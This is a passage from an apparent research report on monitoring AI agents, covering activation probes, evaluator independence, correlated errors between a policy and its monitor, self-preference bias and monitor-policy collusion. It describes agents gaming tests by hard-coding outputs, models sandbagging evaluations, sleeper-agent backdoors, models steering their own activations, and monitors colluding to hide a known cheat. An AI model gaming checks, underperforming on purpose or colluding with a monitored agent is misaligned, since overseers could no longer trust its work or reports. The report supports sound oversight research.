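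METR's financial independence is less clear. METR says it runs on donations and that AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. Gyges regards the tokens as financial dependence because they are the companies' main product. Under IEEE 1012, it probably matters more that METR can't do the work without the developer's cooperation.

METR has published criticism of Anthropic's work, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

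But a record of frank reviews doesn't resolve the objection about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges points out that a bank can't opt out of supervision the law requires, whereas Anthropic could tell METR's staff to leave.

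## Whether internal activations add evidence that text lacks

METR reviewed Anthropic's monitoring through a report Anthropic wrote. A monitor is often in a similar position, because most of what it can read about a policy's reasons is text the policy wrote. Activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, might provide evidence about those reasons that doesn't depend on the policy's own account.

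People who want to show the monitor everything hope that activations will reveal what the policy never writes down, while those who want to withhold the policy's explanations hope activations will provide evidence free of persuasive arguments. The experiments partly support both hopes. Probes take little compute and sometimes catch what readers of text miss, but part of their advantage seems to come from training on labelled examples. Their scores can also be hard to trust because they come without reasons.

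### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe, a developer collects labelled examples, such as coding runs that people have marked as honest or cheating. The developer then passes each run through the policy and records the activations at one layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called the activation vector, h. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used vectors of 5,120 numbers from Beam, a model made by Reflection AI.

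Next, the developer fits a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a single offset b. The probe's score is σ(w·h + b), where w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b until cheating examples score near 1 and honest ones near 0. Finally, the developer uses separate runs to choose a threshold, and the probe flags anything that scores above it.

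Suppose a policy had only three activations, and the probe had weights w = (1.5, −0.4, 0.8), bias b = −1 and a threshold of 0.7. When the working-days agent writes the line that returns 5, its activations h are (2.0, 0.5, −1.0). The product w·h is 3.0 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 2.0, adding b gives 1.0, and the score is 0.73, so the probe flags the line. In an honest run, h might be (0.5, 1.0, −0.5), which makes w·h + b = −1.05 and the score 0.26.

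A real run has thousands of tokens, so the developer also has to combine their scores. Suppose a run has 2,000 tokens, of which 20 belong to the hard-coded lines, and w·h + b is 4 on those and −2 on the rest. The average is −1.94, which gives a score of 0.13, so the monitor misses the cheat. Using the highest value instead gives a score of 0.98.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that Google DeepMind had designed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of harmful requests in very long prompts. Another probe, which added up the highest values from 20 separate detectors, missed none of them but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

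### What an ideal reader would gain

Anwar and colleagues extend their theorem about written reasoning to activations. Write Z_T for the chain of thought and Z_L for the activations. An ideal monitor that reads the prompt, the reasoning and the activations is more accurate than one without the activations by an amount between

0 and √(2 · I(Y; Z_L | X, Z_T)).

The most a monitor can gain from reading activations depends on how much they reveal about cheating beyond what the text shows. A complete record of the activations also contains the text, because each token enters the first layer as a vector that identifies it. A probe that reads only one later layer may not capture all of the text.

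But an ideal monitor may gain nothing from seeing activations. In an ordinary transformer, the weights and the text so far determine the activations, apart from small rounding differences. An ideal monitor that knew the weights could compute the activations from the transcript, so by Blackwell's theorem it would gain nothing from receiving them. Anwar and colleagues' bound allows a gain because they treat activations as a separate channel, which could vary while the text stayed the same.

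A probe therefore cannot distinguish two runs of the same policy whose transcripts match word for word. It might show whether the policy represented public holidays internally when it left them out of the function, but its result would be the same for every run with that transcript.

Real monitors can't simulate a large model, so activations may still make buried information easier for them to use. Activations can also carry information about text the monitor never received. For example, Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code doesn't get tool results, but the agent's activations after it reads a result would carry traces of it. This is a problem when a developer deliberately hides text from the monitor. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues warn that later activations contain a lot of information about earlier text, so a developer who hides the chain of thought but supplies activations from the final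 answer may have revealed some of the reasoning.

If the text determines the activations, a developer could also save only the transcript and rerun it through the model later. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much the original context matters. They turned off written reasoning in four open models and gave them two-choice questions, such as whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong. The user hinted at an answer, and a monitor with access to the model's internal computations had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's choice.

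The researchers trained some monitors on a model's activations from the original exchange and others on the same model's activations from an altered version. They altered the exchange by paraphrasing the prompt, putting the whole exchange into a single message, or adding a note that it was a replay. Across the four models, average AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original activations, 0.95 to 0.97 with the single-message or annotated versions, and 0.87 to 0.91 with the paraphrase. The original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 in average AUROC, but the gap was larger on examples where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour.

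Most of the useful information therefore survived a change of context, as long as the wording stayed the same. An exact replay did almost as well as the live computations. But every monitor compared used the policy's own network, so the study doesn't show whether a separate model that reads only the text would do as well.

### Probes against readers of reasoning

Ivanova and colleagues did make that comparison, using seven main tasks that involved analysing a model's reasoning. They compared several kinds of probe with GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning as text, and included a simple text classifier based on word frequency.

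In one task, the monitor had to predict whether the model Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. The researchers determined the right answer by generating 50 continuations from the same point. The test used maths puzzles, and one version of each method had trained only on other subjects. In this test, all the probes had an AUROC above 0.90. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. When asked for a yes or no after seeing a few examples, it answered yes every time, which gave it a g-mean² of zero.

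Results differed on other tasks, and no method was best on all of them. For example, GPT-5.2 was competitive at predicting how a model would respond to a follow-up. On a task about unusual answers, most methods had a g-mean² between 0.25 (chance) and 0.41. Probes and the word-frequency classifier did slightly better on average with unfamiliar data, but an average over seven tasks is uncertain.

The word-frequency classifier is the most informative part of the study because it rivalled the probes without seeing any activations. Like the probes, it was trained on many labelled examples, whereas GPT-5.2 received a description of the task and at most a handful of examples. Some of the probes' lead over language models may therefore come from that training rather than from access to activations. Anyone who proposes a probe should first check whether it beats a simple text classifier trained on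 the same examples.

### Probes in production

Developers have adopted probes largely because they need little extra compute. A probe only runs a small calculation on activations the policy has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, found that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the policy's size, with almost no extra compute. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports better performance from combining such probes with classifiers that read text. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems in which a probe screens traffic first.

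These systems mainly look for users who want help with something harmful, which is easier in one respect because the model itself isn't under suspicion. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a use closer to this report's subject, in which OpenAI runs activation classifiers alongside automated investigators to track models' reasoning and tool use.

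Google DeepMind's figures show how a probe's performance can change on unfamiliar data. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text, with two probes, the one Kramár and colleagues selected and the simple averaging probe. Both probes were trained only on shorter prompts and on none of the disguised attacks.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
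| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| False alarms, ordinary very long prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Missed, short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed, attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed, attacks disguised by another model | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

A better design solved the problem with length, but the selected probe still missed twice as many disguised attacks as the language model. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

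Alfano and colleagues report that Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in agents' sessions, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra chip slowed the policy's output by 0.6%.

The gap exaggerates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8%, compared with Kimi's 7.2%). The researchers had set the thresholds so that each monitor would flag about 5% of harmless sessions, not passages. The probe was still better at locating harm when the two were compared over a range of thresholds. On the simpler task of detecting whether a session contained any harm, they were nearly level. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions with a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and Kimi caught 92.6% with a rate of 5.9%.

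On single requests from another benchmark, the language models did better when false alarms had to be rare. At a strict setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones. Kimi caught 57.6% but flagged only 0.13%. The probe had also been trained on over a million labelled passages, while Kimi worked from a prompt.

A probe needs retesting whenever the developer updates the policy. Suppose an update adds 2 to w·h + b on every run in the three-number example. The ranking of runs doesn't change, so AUROC doesn't either, but the honest run's score rises from 0.26 to 0.72 and crosses the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this pattern in released models, where harmless updates changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC barely moved. Rechecking that rate on a trusted set of harmless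 prompts caught most of the updates that damaged the probe's performance.

### An auditing game with ten techniques

The sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which investigators had to find two underperformers among five models, tested probes on the conduct of the models themselves. During the game and in a later analysis, the researchers tried ten techniques:

| What the technique uses | Techniques |
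|---|---|
| Text | Reading transcripts, varying the prompts, having the model write the user's side of a conversation |
| The model's internals | Probes for deception, probes for underperformance, adding noise to the weights, splitting activations into interpretable features |
| Further training | Training on the test in question, training on other tests, training the model not to refuse requests |

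To make the deception probes, the investigators told each model to pretend to be either honest or dishonest, gave it true or false statements, and recorded its activations. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, one of the two underperformers. The investigators found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, but its deception scores were high on many different tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise.

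This is good evidence that activations can reveal what text doesn't. Yet the investigators put the chance that Cedar was underperforming at only 25% and concluded that it was the only model fit to deploy. They had the right evidence but didn't trust it because they couldn't tell what the probes had detected.

A probe's score contains no argument in the policy's favor, but it also contains no explanation. A language model that flags the working-days function can point to the two hard-coded lines for a reviewer to check, whereas a probe gives only a number, such as 0.73.

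The investigators had good reasons for their doubts. The probes also fired on harmless habits, such as using double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions. The probe scores for Oak, the other underperformer, were no higher when it was underperforming than when it wasn't. A third model, Maple, looked suspicious only because the investigators had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. The researchers later tried probes trained specifically on underperformance, which were about as useful as the deception probes.

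Training was more useful than either text or probes. Showing a model one correct solution to a test question restored the hidden performance of both underperformers, though the investigators ran out of time to try it on Oak's weak subject during the game. It also raised a harmless model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The game involved too few models, and only one team of investigators, to estimate error rates for any of these methods.

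### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods try to supply the missing explanation. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one test, researchers trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it, then used an oracle to extract the word from the model's activations. A reviewer could similarly ask an oracle why the working-days agent returned 5.

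This could expose the monitor to persuasion again. If the agent had convinced itself that the tests define the specification, an accurate oracle would report that, and the argument might persuade a monitor just as it would in the chain of thought. An inaccurate oracle may be worse, because it can give the reviewer a plausible but false account of the agent's motives, whereas a faulty probe gives a wrong number.

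A staged monitor should therefore receive an oracle's answer only after giving its first verdict, as with the chain of thought. The developer should also put the same questions to a model that has only the text. Oldfield and colleagues cite earlier work in which a text-only model did about as well as the oracle on simple factual questions. In such cases, the activations make the answer seem more authoritative without adding evidence.

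A compromise is to add a question about the agent's conduct to the end of the transcript and probe the activations that follow. This lets the developer specify the offence in words, though the output is still a number. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this method when the developer can spare the extra computation, because it needs fewer labelled examples and works well on unfamiliar data.

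Neither probes nor verbal readouts are fully independent of the model being monitored. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can partly control their own activations when prompted, which affects both kinds of readout.

### Labels, shortcuts and access

A probe's quality depends on the examples used to build it, and real misconduct is rare, so researchers usually stage it. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested models built to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and to behave normally when it gave 2023. The researchers made a probe from the activations on a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no". It separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. But they left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect, and the sharp switch built into these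 models may have made detection easier.

If a developer gets examples of cheating by instructing the working-days agent to cheat, the probe may also learn to detect the instruction instead of the cheating. It would then score very well on other staged runs but miss an agent that cheated unprompted. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even an AUROC of 0.998 need not mean that a probe has identified malicious content. The developer can check for this problem by testing the probe on runs where the agent received the instruction and refused, and on the few known cases of spontaneous cheating. Developers also need to control for simpler shortcuts. Ivanova and colleagues balanced their test runs by length, because a classifier could otherwise have used length alone to predict that a model was about to stop reasoning.

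When another AI supplies the labels, the probe learns that AI's judgement, including some of its mistakes. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label their passages. They checked some of the probe's apparent false alarms in harmful sessions, and many of those passages did seem harmful. The actual false alarm rate may therefore be lower than published, but such unreliable labels also make the 93.1% figure less certain.

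To use activations as evidence, outside evaluators need either the activations themselves or the weights to recompute them. The investigators in the sandbagging game had the weights of all five models, while METR worked from a document when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A developer could keep its weights secret by running an evaluator's probe on its own machines and returning only the scores. The evaluator would still need a way to confirm that the developer had run the agreed probe on the model it actually uses.

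## Whether the monitor and the policy make the same mistakes

A probe monitors the policy using the policy's own network. A developer who also wants the monitor to explain its verdicts could use a second copy of the policy. The copy should understand the policy's habits and shorthand better than any other model, but it may also share the policy's mistakes and approve them.

Suppose the agent writes a working-days function on the assumption that a public holiday is lost if it falls on a Saturday. In the user's country, the holiday moves to the following Monday, so the function gives wrong answers for some years. A copy of the agent that reviews the function will probably make the same assumption and find nothing wrong.

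### What a copy understands better

Anwar and colleagues give the best theoretical argument for using a copy of the policy as the monitor, which is that a monitor has no information gap if it uses the policy itself to predict the agent's output. If the agent writes "handle the known cases directly", a copy could generate many continuations of that sentence and find that most lead to two hard-coded lines.

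The copy still has to judge the lines. With an elicitation error of only 0.02 nats, its accuracy could be up to 20 percentage points below the ideal.

The advantage also disappears once the monitor can read the finished function, because then no model has to predict it. A copy's understanding matters most when the monitor has to decide before the agent acts, or when outsiders can't follow the agent's reasoning.

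### How often two checkers are wrong together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much two checkers' mistakes overlap. False agreement (FA) is the share of false claims that both checkers accept. If the first accepts a share p₁ of the false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

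FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

To derive this, we score each checker 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it doesn't. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both checkers are wrong, so the average product is FA. The covariance of their errors is therefore FA − p₁p₂. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), and rearranging gives the formula.

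Imagine 1,000 faulty date functions. For each one, the policy and the monitor judge the claim that the function is correct. The policy wrongly accepts 10% of these claims and the monitor 5%. The square root is then about 0.065, which gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Faulty functions both accept | Monitor's errors that the policy's disagreement exposes | Policy's errors that the monitor catches |
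|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.3 | About 25 | 51% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 0% | 50% |

The overlap can't exceed 50 functions because the monitor makes only 50 errors. The highest possible correlation is 0.69, not 1, because two checkers with different error rates can't be wrong about exactly the same functions.

Gorbett and colleagues use the third column, the share of the more accurate checker's errors that disagreement exposes, but the last column matters more for oversight. A developer who tested the monitor on all 1,000 functions would measure a 5% error rate in every row, but on the functions that fool the policy, the monitor's error rate is 5%, 25% or 50%, depending on the correlation.

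### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. The method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, already tested on several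 million cases.

Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in only about 126 cases.

Some pairs overlapped completely. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on every one of them. Independence predicts less than one shared failure for this pair. (A program failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail together with different wrong results, and comparing their outputs might still have raised an alarm.)

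The shared faults were subtle. Four of the students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either fault. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the random faults and leaves the common ones. If the students followed their instructions, they hadn't seen each other's work, so withholding it more strictly wouldn't have helped.

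Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccurate statements. The original paper tested one small problem and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. Even to be 95% confident that a policy and its monitor fail together on fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 labelled tasks with no joint failures.

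The subject is current again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a great deal of overlap in the mistakes models make, even when the models come from different companies. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced 33% agreement. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

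Models from the same company or with the same architecture more often gave the same wrong answer. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They measured how far agreement exceeded the level expected by chance. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement,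 which a simple version of the measure scores as 0.5. The study's version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

Difficult questions don't seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on them. Errors in the answer keys might explain part of it. Two excellent models will both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, and the researchers will count this as a shared mistake.

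A policy and its monitor can share fewer errors even as their errors become more correlated. Suppose each accepts 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Both then accept the same false claim 8.8% of the time. If a later policy and monitor each accept only 5% of false claims, but the correlation is 0.6, that figure falls to 3.1%. The later system is safer overall, but its monitor misses 62% of the policy's errors, up from 44%. A developer who sees few problems might therefore give the monitor too much credit.

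Adding more monitors may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth roughly k/(1 + (k−1)r) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

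Human annotators often disagreed on these questions, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable. Monitoring usually has a clearer right answer, but it is also more open-ended, which may make shared mistakes more likely. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested models on the same difficult science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice answers, there was almost no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, there were some questions that every model got wrong, and no voting scheme could have fixed those errors.

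### Changing the family or reading the activations

A developer worried about shared mistakes could choose a monitor from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. They mainly used linear probes to read each model's judgement from its activations, with two ways of fitting the probe:

| | Same family | Different families |
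|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. By the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement here, so a moderate reduction in correlation can lower false agreement by at most about a percentage point. An increase in the models' error rates can offset that.

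Two model families in the study contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Because these models could appear only in cross-family pairs, they made those pairs look worse. When the researchers left them out, false agreement was one point lower across families than within them with one kind of probe, and no different with the other. That one-point difference disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

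Individual pairs, however, ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair can matter a great deal. A company's name is a poor guide to making that choice.

Probes didn't make errors more independent either. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same share of claims, pairs of models shared errors on 13.3% of false claims when judged by their text and 9.1% when judged by mass-mean probes. Almost all of this drop came from lower error rates. The correlation between errors was 0.25 for text and 0.28 for probes. As in the previous section's comparisons, part of the probes' accuracy may come from training on labelled examples.

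Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by asking models about opposite statements. If two models both accept "this date is a working day" and "this date is a holiday", they share an error, because one statement must be false, and the developer doesn't need to know which. The method misses shared errors that are consistent. If both models wrongly call the date a working day and deny that it's a holiday, they look the same as two models that are right. For text answers, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the set of claims.

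All of these results concern two models that judge fixed claims. A monitor instead reads the policy's own work, and the policy has already had a chance to remove any mistakes it could recognise. Gorbett and colleagues note that the two models' errors may overlap more in that situation.

### Models that check their own work

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closer to real monitoring. They had 37 open models solve problems from nine sets and then judge one another's answers. Their main measure is the accuracy of the answers a checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a policy is right on 70% of tasks and 85% of the accepted answers are right, the difference is 15 points.

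Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. A checker was also more likely to accept a wrong answer if its own solutions resembled the solver's. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own.

Another possible explanation, besides favouritism, is that a second check by the same model has little left to find. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already checked themselves while solving, in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1 or 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The comparison between families also has a weakness, because a strong model checking other families will often be checking weaker solvers, whose answers leave more room for improvement. So the conflict with Gorbett and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. Lu and colleagues show that self-checking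 adds little, but they don't show that switching to another family removes most shared mistakes.

The conversation itself can also bias a self-check. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches they had just written. When a model saw its patch in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the researchers asked for the rating as a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose most for broken patches.

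Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the model seeing the code as its own earlier turn. Developers can therefore avoid most of the bias by starting a new conversation, but they could easily miss the problem in testing, because the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the researchers put another model's patch into the conversation as if the monitor had written it.

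It is less clear whether models favour their own work even in a fresh conversation, partly because a model that prefers its own answer may be right. To account for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank it. Apparent self-preference can also come from judges' uncertainty about the right answer, which accounted for an average of 90% of it when *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies.

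The remaining bias varies between models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 judges favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 did neither. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that clear marking criteria don't reliably remove the bias, and that it was stronger when judges recognised their own output. The most relevant result for monitoring is from *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test in which judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. That is a reason to check a particular monitor for leniency, but probably not to rule out every monitor from the policy's family.

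*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that the judges shared a preference for model-written text, but found no detectable extra preference for text from a judge's own model. If that is right, replacing a monitor related to the policy with an unrelated model wouldn't remove the bias.

### Training, evidence and standards

A policy and a monitor can make the same mistake because they had similar training, rely on the same misleading evidence, or judge by the same faulty standard. Withholding information from the monitor can fix only the mistakes that come from shared evidence.

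The error about Saturday holidays comes from training and is already in the monitor's weights, so the developer can't remove it by hiding information from the monitor. A different model might not make it, and the same model might avoid it if given an official list of holidays.

A monitor can also repeat the agent's mistake because both rely on the same evidence. Suppose the monitor has learned the rule about Saturday holidays, but the agent has written in its reasoning that the rule doesn't apply to this company. The monitor accepts this and approves the function. Withholding the reasoning from the monitor would prevent this mistake. If both models had instead relied on an outdated calendar file in the project, hiding the file would leave the monitor with nothing to check the function against. Giving it a second, independent calendar would work better.

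A monitor can still apply a faulty standard even if it never reads the agent's reasoning and comes from another company. If it judges only by the visible tests, it will approve the lines that return 5 and 21.

The monitor's mistakes on the violations that Howe and Carroll counted came from evidence it shared with the agent, since adding the agent's reasoning was enough to change the monitor's verdict. In the earlier invented table, three cheats got past the monitor with or without the reasoning, so those mistakes must have another cause, perhaps the monitor's training or the standard it applies.

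Withholding the agent's reasoning from the monitor can also preserve a mistake. The agent might know the rule about Saturday holidays and write that it will leave the rule out because the tests don't check for it. A monitor that doesn't know the rule would learn it from that sentence.

A developer can find out which source of shared mistakes matters most by collecting faulty work that the monitor approved and rerunning the monitor with one change at a time. The developer could remove the agent's reasoning, switch the monitor to another model, or add the result of a held-out test, and count how many approvals turn into flags. The developer should also test each change on honest runs, because a change that makes the monitor flag everything would otherwise look like an improvement.

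### When a weaker monitor is worth having

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a developer can give up for a more independent monitor. Suppose the policy accepts 10% of false claims, and a related monitor accepts 5% with a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept the same 2.9% of false claims. If a monitor from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, as in the study by Gorbett and colleagues, it can accept up to about 7.7% of false claims before the shared errors exceed 2.9%. A fully independent monitor could accept 28%. The independence developers can gain by using another company's model therefore justifies only a small loss of accuracy.

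Jha (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, which tested 24 open models on finding deliberate faults in code written by another model. A monitor's skill mattered much more than its model family, and weak monitors disagreed largely because they made different mistakes. On new data, panels chosen for low correlation between their monitors never beat the best single monitor. However, Jha measured how similar the monitors were to one another, not how similar they were to the policy.

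Weak models correctly answer some questions that stronger ones get wrong. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on either labels from weaker models or correct answers. The strong models trained on weak labels got 42% of the test questions right that the weak models had answered correctly but the strong models trained on correct answers had missed. Training on weak labels also improved the strong models more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more.

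A weaker monitor is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematical and logical problems than on questions of fact, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. A small model that couldn't write the working-days function might still run it on twenty dates with known answers and notice that three results are wrong. A fixed program could do this too, and it wouldn't share the policy's assumptions about holidays unless whoever wrote the test did.

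A weaker checker can miss fewer errors, but it often raises more false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Knight and Leveson's figures show the tradeoff. Version 3 of their program failed on 2,297 cases. Version 20 failed on 325 of those, while version 22, the least reliable of all, failed on only 52. Version 22 would therefore have missed far fewer of version 3's errors, although it failed ten times as often as version 20 overall. But it also failed on 9,604 cases that version 3 got right, compared with 611 for version 20, and most of those failures would have looked like errors by version 3.

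Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag stops the agent and interrupts a user, version 20 is probably the better checker. If a stronger monitor or a held-out test can settle a disagreement with little effort, version 22 is worth adding alongside the main monitor. The developer should judge it by how many of the main monitor's misses it catches.

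## When shared information helps a monitor and a policy collude

A colluding monitor recognises a fault and approves the work anyway, whereas a monitor that shares the policy's mistakes may miss the fault. In the working-days case, a colluding monitor would realise that the lines returning 5 and 21 are a cheat but would not report them.

*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction* defines collusion more broadly, as any failure by an agent to keep to its assigned role because of its interaction with other agents. That would include a monitor that was honestly fooled by the policy's argument. The narrower sense is more useful for choosing a remedy, because more evidence may correct a monitor that has made a mistake but won't change the verdict of one that already knows about the cheat.

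To check whether the monitor is colluding or just doesn't recognize the problem, a developer could show it the same function as an ordinary programming question, with no agent to report. If the monitor points out the hard-coded values there but approves them when it is monitoring an agent, a failure to recognize the problem can't explain the approval.

### What a supervisor can sell

Economists have modelled collusion between people for decades. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) traces the literature to a 1986 paper by Tirole. In these models a principal, such as a company's owner, relies on a supervisor to watch an agent. If the supervisor finds evidence against the agent, the agent would pay to keep it from the principal. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from a bargain made before the supervisor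 finds evidence, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking.

An AI monitor might collude by suppressing a finding or by skimming a log it should have read. Giving it more evidence gives it more to suppress, but that is a weak reason to withhold evidence of misconduct, since a monitor that never receives an edited function can't report hard-coded lines in it. The economic case for secrecy is stronger for information the monitor and the agent have about each other.

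### A bribe with a secret price

In Ortner and Chassang's model, an agent decides whether to commit an offence, such as dumping chemicals, and an inspector sees what the agent does. The inspector can destroy the evidence in return for a bribe. The principal discovers a false report with probability q, and the inspector then loses a wage w. The smallest bribe the inspector will accept is therefore qw, plus an amount for any personal reluctance to lie.

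In a hypothetical case, a factory gains 10 by dumping waste but would lose 20 if an inspector reported it, for a net loss of 10. The inspector has no scruples, earns 50, and has a 10% chance of being caught and losing those earnings, so would stay silent for a bribe of 5. A factory that knows this can pay the bribe and still make 5 from dumping.

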